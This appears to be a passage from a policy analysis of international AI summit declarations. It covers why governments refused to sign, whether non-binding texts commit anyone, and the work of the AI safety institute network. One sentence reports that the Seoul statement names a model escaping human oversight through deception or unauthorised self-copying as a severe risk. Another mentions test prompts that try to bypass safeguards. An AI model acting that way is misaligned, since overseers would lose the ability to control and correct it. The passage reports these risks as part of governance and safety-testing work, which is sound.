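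Neither China nor the two hosts, Britain and South Korea, seem to have explained China's absence. *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the House of Commons record of a debate the day after the summit, shows the opposition spokesman Chris Bryant asking the government whether China had signed. The minister, Saqib Bhatti, answered several of his other questions but not that one. Bhatti later said it was "really important for China to be in the room". The South Korean president's office also hoped the contact would lead Chinese leaders to join future summits, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Neither host spoke of a refusal, perhaps because both wanted China to come back.

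China's reasons for not signing have to be inferred, and the best clues are in the ministers' statement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database. The ministers said they would act on the priorities discussed on the summit's first day, at a leaders' session to which China was not invited. They also planned to share test data through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". China had no AI safety institute at the time, although another Chinese body might have counted as a relevant institution. The ministers recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting outside testing of powerful models developed in their own countries, which Beijing may not have wanted to say about Chinese companies. The statement's reference to human rights law is a less likely reason, because China had accepted a mention of human rights at Bletchley.

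The cause could also have been administrative. The organisers told the European Commission only at a late stage that they wanted governments to sign documents, and Chinese officials may have had too little time to get approval.

China's position at Bletchley had also been awkward. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for the second day and declined to say why. China's science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, though he was not in the group photograph. A government that is only partly included in a summit has less reason to support the declaration its hosts write. But no public record shows that Chinese officials reasoned this way in Seoul.

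### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

On the closing day, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer explained why the UK had not signed. He said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He also said it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security".

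A government that finds a text incomplete can still sign it and ask for more next time. It has a much better reason to refuse a text that contradicts its policy, but the spokesman did not identify a sentence that did.

Five months later, a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision again, and a minister replied by letter (Twycross, 2025). She repeated the first complaint almost word for word and added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Britain therefore did not object to sustainability as a subject, though the United States reportedly did.

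The text of the Paris statement supports the British complaint. Its body does not contain the word "security", and on governance the signatories mostly took note of discussions held elsewhere. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Both views can be right, because the government objected to what the text left out.

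British ministers denied that they had followed Washington. "This isn't about the US," the prime minister's spokesman said. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* reported that Alex Norris, the communities minister, gave the same answer when a television interviewer asked whether Britain had sided with the new administration.

Several outsiders were unconvinced by Britain's explanation for refusing to sign. John Tasioulas, an Oxford professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought Britain had acted partly to align itself with the United States and partly because it already preferred a less precautionary approach than the EU's. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that she could not tell whether the government objected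 to any particular part of the declaration, and wondered if it was trying to "stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Even UKAI, a trade body that supported the refusal, welcomed it partly as a way to keep working closely with American partners. The BBC reported that Britain was also trying to protect its relations with the Trump administration during a dispute over steel tariffs. This gave Britain a motive to stay close to Washington, but does not prove that the motive influenced its decision.

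Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi a year later is better evidence that it had followed the United States in Paris. The New Delhi declaration contains very little on security, so Britain would probably have refused again if it had applied its Paris standard strictly. The obvious difference is that the United States also endorsed this declaration. British officials may also have concluded that staying out had gained them little. Still, Canada, Japan and Australia are close American allies too, and all three signed in Paris without the United States.

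The US government does not seem to have published any reason for its refusal. Reporters heard second-hand that American officials disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". CSIS adds that they reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech on the summit's closing day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He had come to talk about AI opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". DW quotes his warning that countries relying on cheap technology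 from authoritarian states were chaining themselves to a "master" that wanted control of their information infrastructure.

Vance wanted international regimes that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", and he said that the United States was open to working with others. His argument about regulation doesn't explain the refusal to sign the Paris statement well, because the signatories promised hardly any regulation. The reported dislike of the statement's vocabulary and multilateral tone explains it better. Still, the speech is evidence of the administration's mood, which makes it unlikely that a small change in wording would have persuaded it to sign.

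### New Delhi: the United States signs

People at the New Delhi summit widely expected the declaration on Friday 20 February 2026, but India released it late on Saturday. Nolan reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it by then, but gave no reason for the delay. The most likely reason is that India was still collecting endorsements. The wording had hardly changed since 10 February, the European Commission did not announce until Friday that the EU would endorse the text, and three more countries joined within days of its release.

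In the same week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech to the summit. He urged other countries to base their AI infrastructure on American technology and build their own capabilities on top of it. A year earlier, the United States had refused to sign a statement even though its signatories had promised very little. This time it accepted one, while making clear that it had little interest in global governance.

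One explanation is that the text had become acceptable because it contained so few commitments. Its projects were voluntary and the governments left safety measures largely to industry, so an administration worried about foreign rules for American companies could find almost nothing to object to. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them.

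The other explanation is that Washington accepts international cooperation as long as it is voluntary and no central body supervises it. If so, Kratsios could support a list of optional projects and oppose global oversight in the same speech without contradicting himself. The administration also likes smaller arrangements that it leads. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains and advanced manufacturing that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel.

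The second explanation, a preference for voluntary cooperation, can't by itself account for why the United States refused the Paris statement and accepted the other text, because the Paris statement was also non-binding and set up no body with power over anyone. The explanation would be more convincing if officials had seen the UN scientific panel, which the Paris signatories reaffirmed, as a step towards the kind of governance they rejected.

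The first explanation is stronger, but it is also incomplete. India kept some of the themes that the Americans had reportedly disliked. Nolan described the declaration as built around inclusive, human-centric AI, and one of its main subjects was wider access to the technology.

The relationship with the host may explain the rest of why the United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. Vance went to Paris to criticise European regulation, so signing a European-hosted text would have weakened his message. In New Delhi the Americans were promoting their technology to India and bringing it into an alliance. Refusing to sign its declaration that week would have been an odd way to treat a new partner, and signing had almost no downside for them.

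### What a refusal tells other governments

A refusal to sign attracts attention only when other governments expected a signature. China's decision not to sign the Seoul ministers' statement prompted one question in Parliament, which went unanswered. According to CSIS, the American and British refusals dominated the news from Paris. Both countries had supported every earlier text in the summit series, which Britain started.

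Other governments also learn little from a refusal unless the country explains whether it objected to a sentence, the whole exercise, the host or the timetable. Britain gave two short reasons but did not say what wording it would have accepted. A negotiator preparing the next summit would have known that Britain wanted more on security, but not what kind of commitment it had in mind. The negotiator could at least have worked out from Vance's speech which subjects to avoid.

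The harm to a government that refuses to sign seems to be mostly reputational. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. LBC reported that the decision could look like a snub to President Macron, but the government's spokesman, asked by reporters, said it was not worried about upsetting France. Nobody appears to have excluded Britain from anything. It still took part in the Paris agreements that interested it, and a year later it appeared among the supporters in New Delhi.

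China gained a small advantage by signing in Paris. It could present itself as the more cooperative of the two leading AI powers at the same summit where Vance warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes. That probably mattered more to governments that hadn't yet chosen between American and Chinese technology than to America's allies.

The US refusal also hurt the signatories, because a text on AI governance means less without the country where most of the leading developers are based. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and a focus on existing work at the UN and elsewhere. They cited the lack of tangible results, not the two refusals, but the US refusal can't have helped the case for another summit.

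### Do more signatures mean weaker words?

A host that wants another government to sign usually has to remove or soften part of the declaration. Governments that want a stronger text will often sign a weaker one anyway, so most of the pressure on the host comes from governments that can refuse to sign until the text is weakened.

China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, which was more demanding than the summit texts before and after it. The ministers named abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, such as helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or escaping human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to define thresholds for such risks and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Governments came closest to setting limits in this statement, and it is the only text open to China that China did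 not endorse. It had endorsed the broader Bletchley text, and it later endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts.

The same pattern is clearer in military AI. Governments hold separate summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries including China endorsed a modest "call to action" (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*). At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the hosts proposed a blueprint that covered human oversight, risk assessment and compliance with international law. Its supporters also agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

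This time China did not sign and gave no immediate explanation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada speculated in *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) that China had strategic reasons. India and Israel also attended without signing, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that the first summit had been about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action. He added that they had to be realistic that "we will never have the whole world on board". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not.

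The United States declined to sign the non-binding A Coruña text only two weeks before it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Voluntary wording was therefore not enough to win an American signature, at least on a military subject, so the content must have mattered too.

Weak wording doesn't guarantee a long list of signatories, because governments can have conflicting objections. Officials weakened the Paris declaration during drafting, but the United States and Britain still refused to sign. Clearer language on global governance might have won over Britain, but it would have moved the text further from the position of the United States, which reportedly already thought it too multilateral. Dropping the language on inclusion might have pleased the United States but annoyed many of the countries that France most wanted to attract.

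A declaration can attract many signatories without being vague. The Bletchley Declaration had some substance and the support of both the United States and China, probably because the subject was new to most governments and few had fixed positions to defend.

India's extra day may have brought in more supporters, but it can't have weakened the declaration, because the wording was already settled. A host weakens a text earlier, when it guesses what reluctant governments will accept. This effect is hard to measure because the sentences a host never proposed don't appear in any draft.

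The number of signatories is also a poor measure of a text's reach. For a commitment on testing advanced models, it matters far more whether the United States and China have signed than whether the total is 60 or 90. But a host seeking support for sharing computing power or training needs a long list of countries without leading developers. India wanted this broad support, and it also got the signatures of the United States and China.

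### Should a government sign a weak text?

Signing requires little of a government and keeps it in the negotiations over the next text. The Bletchley delegations expressed general concern about advanced AI, and within six months ministers in Seoul had turned this into named risks and a plan for thresholds. A government that rejected the first text as too vague would have been in a worse position to shape the second. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that institutions and money mattered far more than the Paris communiqué, and he preferred to concentrate on the new bodies that the summit had launched. If he is right, signing is a minor courtesy, and refusing only annoys the people a government has to work with in those bodies.

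Opponents of signing argue that a weak text does harm. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. Every government that signed in both Seoul and Paris also helped let its own promise on thresholds lapse. On this view, a government that refuses at least draws attention to what is missing. A major AI power that signs everything also loses bargaining strength, because hosts have no reason to offer it better wording.

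The strength of this argument depends on what happens after a refusal, and the experience since Paris is discouraging. The British government said it had not signed there because the text was too thin on security. The next summit's declaration contained even less about dangerous AI systems, and Britain signed it. India, the host, had to win back both Britain and the United States. A rational host in that position would write a declaration nobody could object to, because satisfying Britain's complaint would have been far harder. A refusal therefore seems likely to weaken the next text, unless the government that refused says publicly what it would have signed.

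Britain could have published a paragraph on national security and invited others to support it. It was well placed to try, since it had hosted the first summit and had one of the strongest testing institutes. Other governments could then have seen whether Britain's objection was serious, and India would have had a proposal to accept or reject.

Governments also have options between signing and refusing. Italy voted for the EU to support the Paris text while recording that it had not decided whether to join one of the projects. A government can also join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. Most governments that think a text says too little would probably do best to sign it and say in public what it lacks, because that has fewer drawbacks for them than refusing and gives other countries more information. The exception is a text that contradicts a government's own policy,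 because signing it would mislead the other signatories.

### Refusing a scientists' agenda

Nobody asks governments to sign the Singapore Consensus, so they can't refuse it as the United States refused the Paris statement. They can ignore it by funding other research, without having to explain why, and they can discourage their employees from taking part. Neither is likely to make the news, because nobody expects governments to sign the document.

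Only individuals can decline to join a research agenda written by scientists. A researcher may turn down the invitation, withdraw after reading a draft, or ask the organisers to leave their name off the list. The organisers don't publish the names of people who said no, so a missing name could mean disagreement, a busy schedule or no invitation. Someone who wants their objection known has to write a critique or a competing agenda. That takes more effort than staying off a list, but it gives readers reasons, which Britain and the United States mostly failed to do when they refused to sign in Paris.

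People who reject a summit statement can also write research agendas. About ten weeks after the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign in Paris, its president, Max Tegmark, took part in the Singapore meeting, which he had helped to plan. The institute could not get stronger language on safety into the Paris statement, which depended on governments. The Singapore text did not depend on them, so Tegmark could help to make safety its central subject.

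Scientists can publish a research agenda without any government's agreement, so they don't have to weaken a topic to gain a country's support. But when they later need governments to fund the work, no minister has promised anything. Some scientists try to avoid that problem by asking governments to back their text, as the organisers of the International AI Safety Report do, and governments can then refuse.

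## What does a signature commit a government to?

A government that endorses a summit statement takes on no duty under international law, and no other government can take it to court for ignoring the text. But critics can quote the statement back at the government. How much this helps them depends on the verbs officials chose and whether anyone could check that the government did what it promised.

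### How lawyers tell a treaty from a political text

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the rules for making and interpreting treaties, defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. A document called "minutes" or "agreement" is therefore a treaty only if the governments meant to create legal duties, which judges work out from the wording and the circumstances.

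Two cases at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, show how this works. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels to discuss a quarrel over the Aegean seabed. They gave the press a communiqué that nobody had signed or initialled, recording their decision that the Court should resolve the matter. Greece sued the next year, arguing that "decided" and "must be resolved" were words of obligation. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was obviously not an agreement under international law.

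The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's general point because it knew of no rule that prevented a communiqué from being a treaty. But the judges found that this one contained no immediate, unconditional promise to let either side sue. Before the meeting, Turkey had offered only to go to court jointly, after the two sides had negotiated the questions. The prime ministers had also moved up a meeting of experts on the seabed, which was hard to reconcile with such a promise. Greece had not cited the communiqué as grounds for suing until it filed the case. The judges declined to say what other effects the communiqué might have.

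Sixteen years later, the Court reached the opposite result. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed minutes in Doha in December 1990 about a dispute over islands and a sea boundary. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would keep mediating until May 1991. After that, the dispute could go to court on terms that Bahrain had drafted and Qatar had accepted. When Qatar sued, Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never thought he was signing a binding agreement, and that he could not have done so under Bahrain's constitution.

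In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that it did not need to consider what Bahrain's foreign minister had intended when he signed minutes agreed with Qatar. The minutes listed commitments, some of which took effect at once, so he could not say afterwards that they only recorded "a political understanding". The court also gave no weight to Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the UN, or to any failure by Qatar to follow its own constitution.

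A government cannot easily avoid being held to the clear wording of a text by pointing to what its minister privately believed, so Britain's advice to its officials to write "will" instead of "shall" makes sense.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell binding texts from non-binding ones. In June, Fife (2026) presented the drafting committee's first five conclusions in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Under these conclusions, whether a text is binding depends on the participants' common intention, judged case by case from all the evidence together. A clause declaring a text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question, though other provisions may contradict it. The lack of such a clause does not make a text binding. The committee wants to clarify the subject without prescribing rules. It has postponed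 its list of indicators until next year.

Some texts are harder to classify because they mix binding and non-binding promises. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, cites the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, which is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. Mathias Forteau, who leads the International Law Commission's work on the subject, had written that one binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty. After members raised examples like this one, he said he would deal with the exceptions in his commentary. Applying the test to a summit statement therefore means reading each sentence.

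### Are the summit statements treaties?

No summit statement appears to declare its whole text non-binding. In New Delhi, the governments described a charter on sharing AI resources, the Trusted AI Commons and guidelines in general as "voluntary and non-binding", but not the declaration itself. What a signature commits a government to therefore has to be judged from the wording and the circumstances.

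The wording of the summit statements clearly suggests that they are not legally binding. The ministers in Doha had agreed on a date and on what could happen after it, whereas the Bletchley governments set no deadline for their research network. The Seoul ministers came closest to the Doha minutes, but they only stated an aim to have proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The statements also lack the usual provisions of a treaty, such as rules on ratification, withdrawal and disputes.

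The circumstances also suggest that these texts are not treaties. Governments could join most of them after the summit by telling the host, and no government ratified any of them. The Council of the European Union headed its file on the Paris statement "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument). That shows only what the EU intended, and the judgment on the Doha minutes is a reason not to rely too much on one side's internal procedures. But no government seems to have claimed that any of the four summits produced a treaty. Taken together, the evidence makes it easy to conclude that they did not.

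The labels given to summit declarations confuse readers more than the texts do. The UK government called the Bletchley Declaration a "landmark agreement", which is accurate because lawyers also use "agreement" for non-binding texts. Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI* (2026) described the New Delhi text as both a treaty and non-binding, which is a contradiction because treaties are binding.

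### A scale of verbs

Diplomats have no official ranking of verbs, but they broadly agree on which ones are weak. The table runs from weak to strong.

| Verb | Phrase from a summit text | What critics could fairly blame a government for |
|---|---|---|
| take note, note | New Delhi: "we take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI"; Paris: "we note the voluntary commitments" | Almost nothing, unless it denies that the thing exists |
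| welcome, commend | Bletchley: "We welcome the international community's efforts so far to cooperate on AI" | Undermining efforts that it had praised |
| affirm | Seoul annex: "We affirm that safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" | Arguing the opposite, or adopting a policy that plainly contradicts it |
| intend | Seoul annex: "We intend to coordinate our efforts to maximise efficiency, define priorities, report progress" | Making no attempt, or never reporting |
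| resolve | Bletchley: "resolve" to support a research network on frontier AI safety | Giving the network no money, staff or political help |
| commit | New Delhi: "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" | Very little, because an aspiration is not an act |
| shall | None of the four summits | Breaking a legal duty, if the text is a treaty |

The New Delhi governments used almost the strongest verb on the scale, but attached it to "aspirations", so no government could clearly break its promise. The Seoul leaders used a weaker verb for something that outsiders can check. A journalist can ask an institute for its progress report, and it will be awkward for the institute not to have one. A negotiator can therefore make a text sound firm without committing a government to anything by choosing a strong verb and a vague object.

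A government's commitment also depends on who is supposed to act. The Bletchley governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans. If a developer publishes nothing, the fault is mainly the developer's, and critics could blame its home government only if it never asked the developer to be open.

Officials often leave themselves another way to avoid a commitment in the rest of the sentence. If a Seoul signatory is criticized for never sharing test results with another, it can reply that the leaders only listed steps that they "may" take. Critics would have a stronger case if it had taken none of those steps.

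### How a non-binding text can still bind

The International Law Commission defines these agreements as ones that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. According to Fife, the committee added "as such" because a non-binding text may still have important consequences.

Summit declarations probably most often take effect through budgets. An official who wants money for AI testing has a stronger case if a minister has just endorsed testing at a summit, because a finance ministry that refuses would have to explain why the government is ignoring its own statement. Once a ministry signs a grant agreement with a university, the university can usually enforce it under domestic law, even though the declaration itself remains non-binding.

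A government also commits itself when it sets up an institution to carry out a statement, and it does so more firmly than through the statement's wording. It can forget a sentence about research without deciding to, but to end the work of an institute with a director, a lease and a hundred staff, somebody has to close it or cut its budget, and the staff and partners abroad will object.

A text that began with little authority can gain more when later texts repeat it. The eleven Seoul signatories acknowledged the British chair's statement on safety testing in the first sentence of their annex, which made it hard for any of them to say afterward that the chair had exaggerated.

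Repeating commitments in later declarations can also weaken them. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the Paris text as building on the work of the two earlier declarations, but the Paris signatories only noted the commitments made at those summits. A government accused of neglecting those commitments could point to the weak verb that 60 signatories had since chosen.

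Domestic law can give a declaration legal force that it lacks between states. A parliament could copy a definition from the declaration into a statute, or a court could use the declaration to interpret an ambiguous word. The EU's rules already attach legal consequences to endorsing such texts, as the case over the Swiss memorandum showed.

A non-binding text can also affect the meaning of a treaty. Judges interpreting a treaty take account of what its parties later agreed about it, and some members of the drafting committee stressed that such an agreement doesn't have to be binding. Governments that join an AI treaty could issue a joint statement on what counts as a serious risk, and a court could rely on it. The four summit statements are unlikely to have this effect, because governments did not write them to interpret any treaty.

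Critics can publicly reproach a government for breaking a promise that isn't legally binding, but the government must first have made one. After the New Delhi summit, Amnesty International complained that it had secured no concrete commitments and that voluntary pledges were no substitute for enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Amnesty could say that the governments had promised too little, but it could hardly accuse any of them of breaking the declaration. Weak verbs protect a government from that accusation, but they also make its signature look empty.

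### What does a scientists' agenda commit?

Scientists who write a research agenda put their names to it. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus don't promise to work on its topics, so nobody could criticize one for spending the next year on something else. Someone who signs an IDAIS statement risks a little more, because they would be expected to explain themselves if they later argued against it.

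Employers are not committed either, unlike the companies that made pledges in Seoul, which critics can hold to what they said.

An expert agenda doesn't even count as a non-binding agreement under the International Law Commission's draft definition, which covers texts between states, between international organisations, or between the two. The definition also covers texts made by ministries, cities and state agencies. The drafting committee left out the phrase "other entities" because readers might think it included private bodies.

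A Singaporean state agency organised the meeting, and such an agency could make a non-binding agreement with a foreign counterpart. But the foreign officials contributed as individuals, so there was no counterpart to agree with. If their institutes had adopted the text in their own names, it would have become an agreement between public bodies.

A state can also bind itself without a treaty partner. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by public statements from its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Those statements concerned a specific act. Hosting a meeting and publishing its results, as Singapore did, falls far short of that kind of commitment. Singapore's ministers have praised the Consensus and spoken of offers to fund projects based on it, but they don't seem to have promised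 to fund the whole list or any particular part of it.

The sponsorship therefore has no legal effect. It matters somewhat politically, because if Singapore does not fund the priorities it recommends, other governments can fairly ask why. They could not fairly ask Japan the same question just because some of its officials had contributed.

### The convention that does bind, once it is in force

The Council of Europe (2026) calls its AI convention, which foreign ministers adopted in May 2024, the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Among other things, its parties must ensure that AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. A party that ignored this obligation would be breaking international law.

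Governments usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, which means formally agreeing to be bound. In between, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it won't join. The United States and Britain both signed the AI convention in September 2024. For now, their signatures oblige them only to avoid defeating the convention's purpose, and they don't have to apply its rules.

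On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the convention and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The convention then takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if all four ratifications had come in November 2026, it could not have taken effect before March 2027.

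Because the convention is a treaty, the European Parliament had to consent before the EU could ratify it. Parliament did so by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Council of the European Union's *Declarations of the European Union* (2025), the EU undertook to apply the convention's principles to private companies through its AI Act. Companies in the EU are subject to the Act whether or not the convention takes effect. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". No summit statement has included a request for governments to put such a choice on record.

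### Could a treaty set research priorities?

States can make research a legal duty under international law, and they have done so before. The UN's 1992 climate convention requires its parties to promote and cooperate in climate research, though the words "as appropriate" soften part of this duty. CERN's founding states accepted a much firmer duty in the 1950s. Under its convention, each member pays a share of its costs based on national income, and the members' delegates vote on the research programme.

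A treaty on AI safety research could follow either model. Under the climate model, governments would have to support the research, but each would decide how much to do and on which topics. Lawyers could rarely prove that a government had done too little. A duty to pay a fixed share is much easier to enforce, so fewer governments would accept it.

Writing the research priorities into a treaty would be a mistake. The Council of Europe's convention was still not in force more than two years after its adoption, whereas the Singapore scientists revised their whole list in about 14 months. States that had ratified the 2025 list would have had to amend a treaty to keep up. States could instead fix only the contributions and voting rules in the treaty, as CERN's members did, and leave the choice of topics to a body that meets every year.

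## What have governments done after each kind of document?

No AI treaty obliges governments to pay for safety research, so each government decides for itself what to do after a summit. Their most visible joint project is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counted the network among the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summits. The Seoul leaders said in their annex on safety science that they aimed to build it, so the annex is the best test of whether a non-binding text changes what governments do.

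### What had started before Seoul

British officials described the annex in firmer terms than the leaders had used. In the UK government press release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, they said the countries had committed to launching the network and that its work "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring incidents. The leaders had only listed steps they "may" take.

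Much of the work was also already under way. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes, and Britain had given its own an initial £100 million. The EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out. Five of the eleven signatories thus had a suitable body before they signed. Britain had agreed to work with the United States earlier that year, and it announced a partnership with Canada in the same month as the summit. In the main Seoul Declaration, as published by the UK government, the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes.

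Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, France set one up early in 2025, and Australia announced one late that year. Canada had budgeted for its institute a month before the summit, so the annex can't have prompted it. The annex may have encouraged the other three countries, since a government that had announced a network of institutes could seem inconsistent if it didn't have one.

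### The first meeting and its money

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after the annex. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the annex but took part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed it.

At the meeting, governments and a private foundation announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (images, sound, video and text made with AI). South Korea promised most of it, $7.2 million over four years. The United States promised $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for work that included this subject. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so some of that money may never have reached researchers.

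The total was only about a tenth of Britain's initial budget for its own institute, and the Seoul leaders hadn't mentioned synthetic content in the annex. Governments could easily agree on the subject because they all worry about fake videos, and research on spotting them doesn't require access to companies' secrets.

### Three joint tests

The institutes have also tested models together. In the first exercise, which they presented in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made things up when asked to answer from a given text. They mainly wanted to find out whether different institutes could test the same model in a comparable way. They learned that details such as prompt wording or model settings can change the score, so institutes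 need to agree on them beforehand.

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The institutes also used an AI system to judge the answers, and it didn't always agree with the human reviewers. A company that relies on automatic scoring in English could therefore miss problems that its users in Kenya would run into.

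The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The testers said that agent testing was still so new that they focused on how to run such tests rather than on what the results showed about the models.

These exercises were useful to testers, but they didn't show whether a particular new model was safe to release. The first two used models that anyone can download, so the institutes didn't have to ask a company for access. The United States, which helped lead the first exercise, is not named as a participant in the second or third.

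Some members have continued in pairs. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents could complete routine office work without leaking data.

### A new name for the network

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science behind testing. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain became the network's coordinator, and officials said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

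American politics probably played a part in it too. The Trump administration had taken "safety" out of the name of its own institute six months earlier, and it later did the same with a consortium of about 280 organisations that works on AI measurement (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). NIST (2026), the agency that runs the American institute, said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The other members may have accepted a narrower description of their work to keep the Americans in, and all ten members were still in the network in July 2026.

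That month the network, whose new initials are NAAIMES, met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed its first guide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent testers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks, draw out what a model can do, make results comparable and keep records. Three members also published short papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product instead of the model alone, and France's wrote about what to test first when time and money are short. Canada's argued that testers should be open about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. The network plans to work on agents next.

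The table compares the seven steps in the UK government's copy of the annex with what governments had done before and after it.

| Step the leaders listed | Before the Seoul summit | Since the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Make use of existing initiatives | Four national institutes and the EU's AI Office | The network's guide builds on an American one |
| Strengthen one another's capacity | Britain's agreement with the United States | Joint exercises; Britain and Canada renewed their partnership |
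| Share information about models | The testing plan from Bletchley | Britain's early access to American models came into doubt in September 2026 |
| Monitor harms and incidents | A public database of incidents at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Singapore proposed a reporting trial in October 2026 |
| Exchange or create tests and data sets | Mostly work between two countries | Three joint exercises, including the translated prompts |
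| Set up shared technical resources | Britain had published its testing software | Britain published a playbook for engineers |
| Promote research security | National rules | Canada's paper on what testers should keep back |

Governments have done most on joint testing and least on incidents. Twenty-nine months after the leaders listed incident monitoring, Singapore's prime minister was still proposing a trial. AsiaOne reported that he argued lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company. Institutes can share a benchmark without embarrassing anyone, but a country that reports an incident is usually disclosing a failure by one of its own companies or agencies.

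### Who gets to test new models

Sharing information about unreleased models has depended heavily on Washington. Since the Bletchley summit, Britain's institute has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of weaknesses in this testing, citing the annual report of the government department that runs it. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

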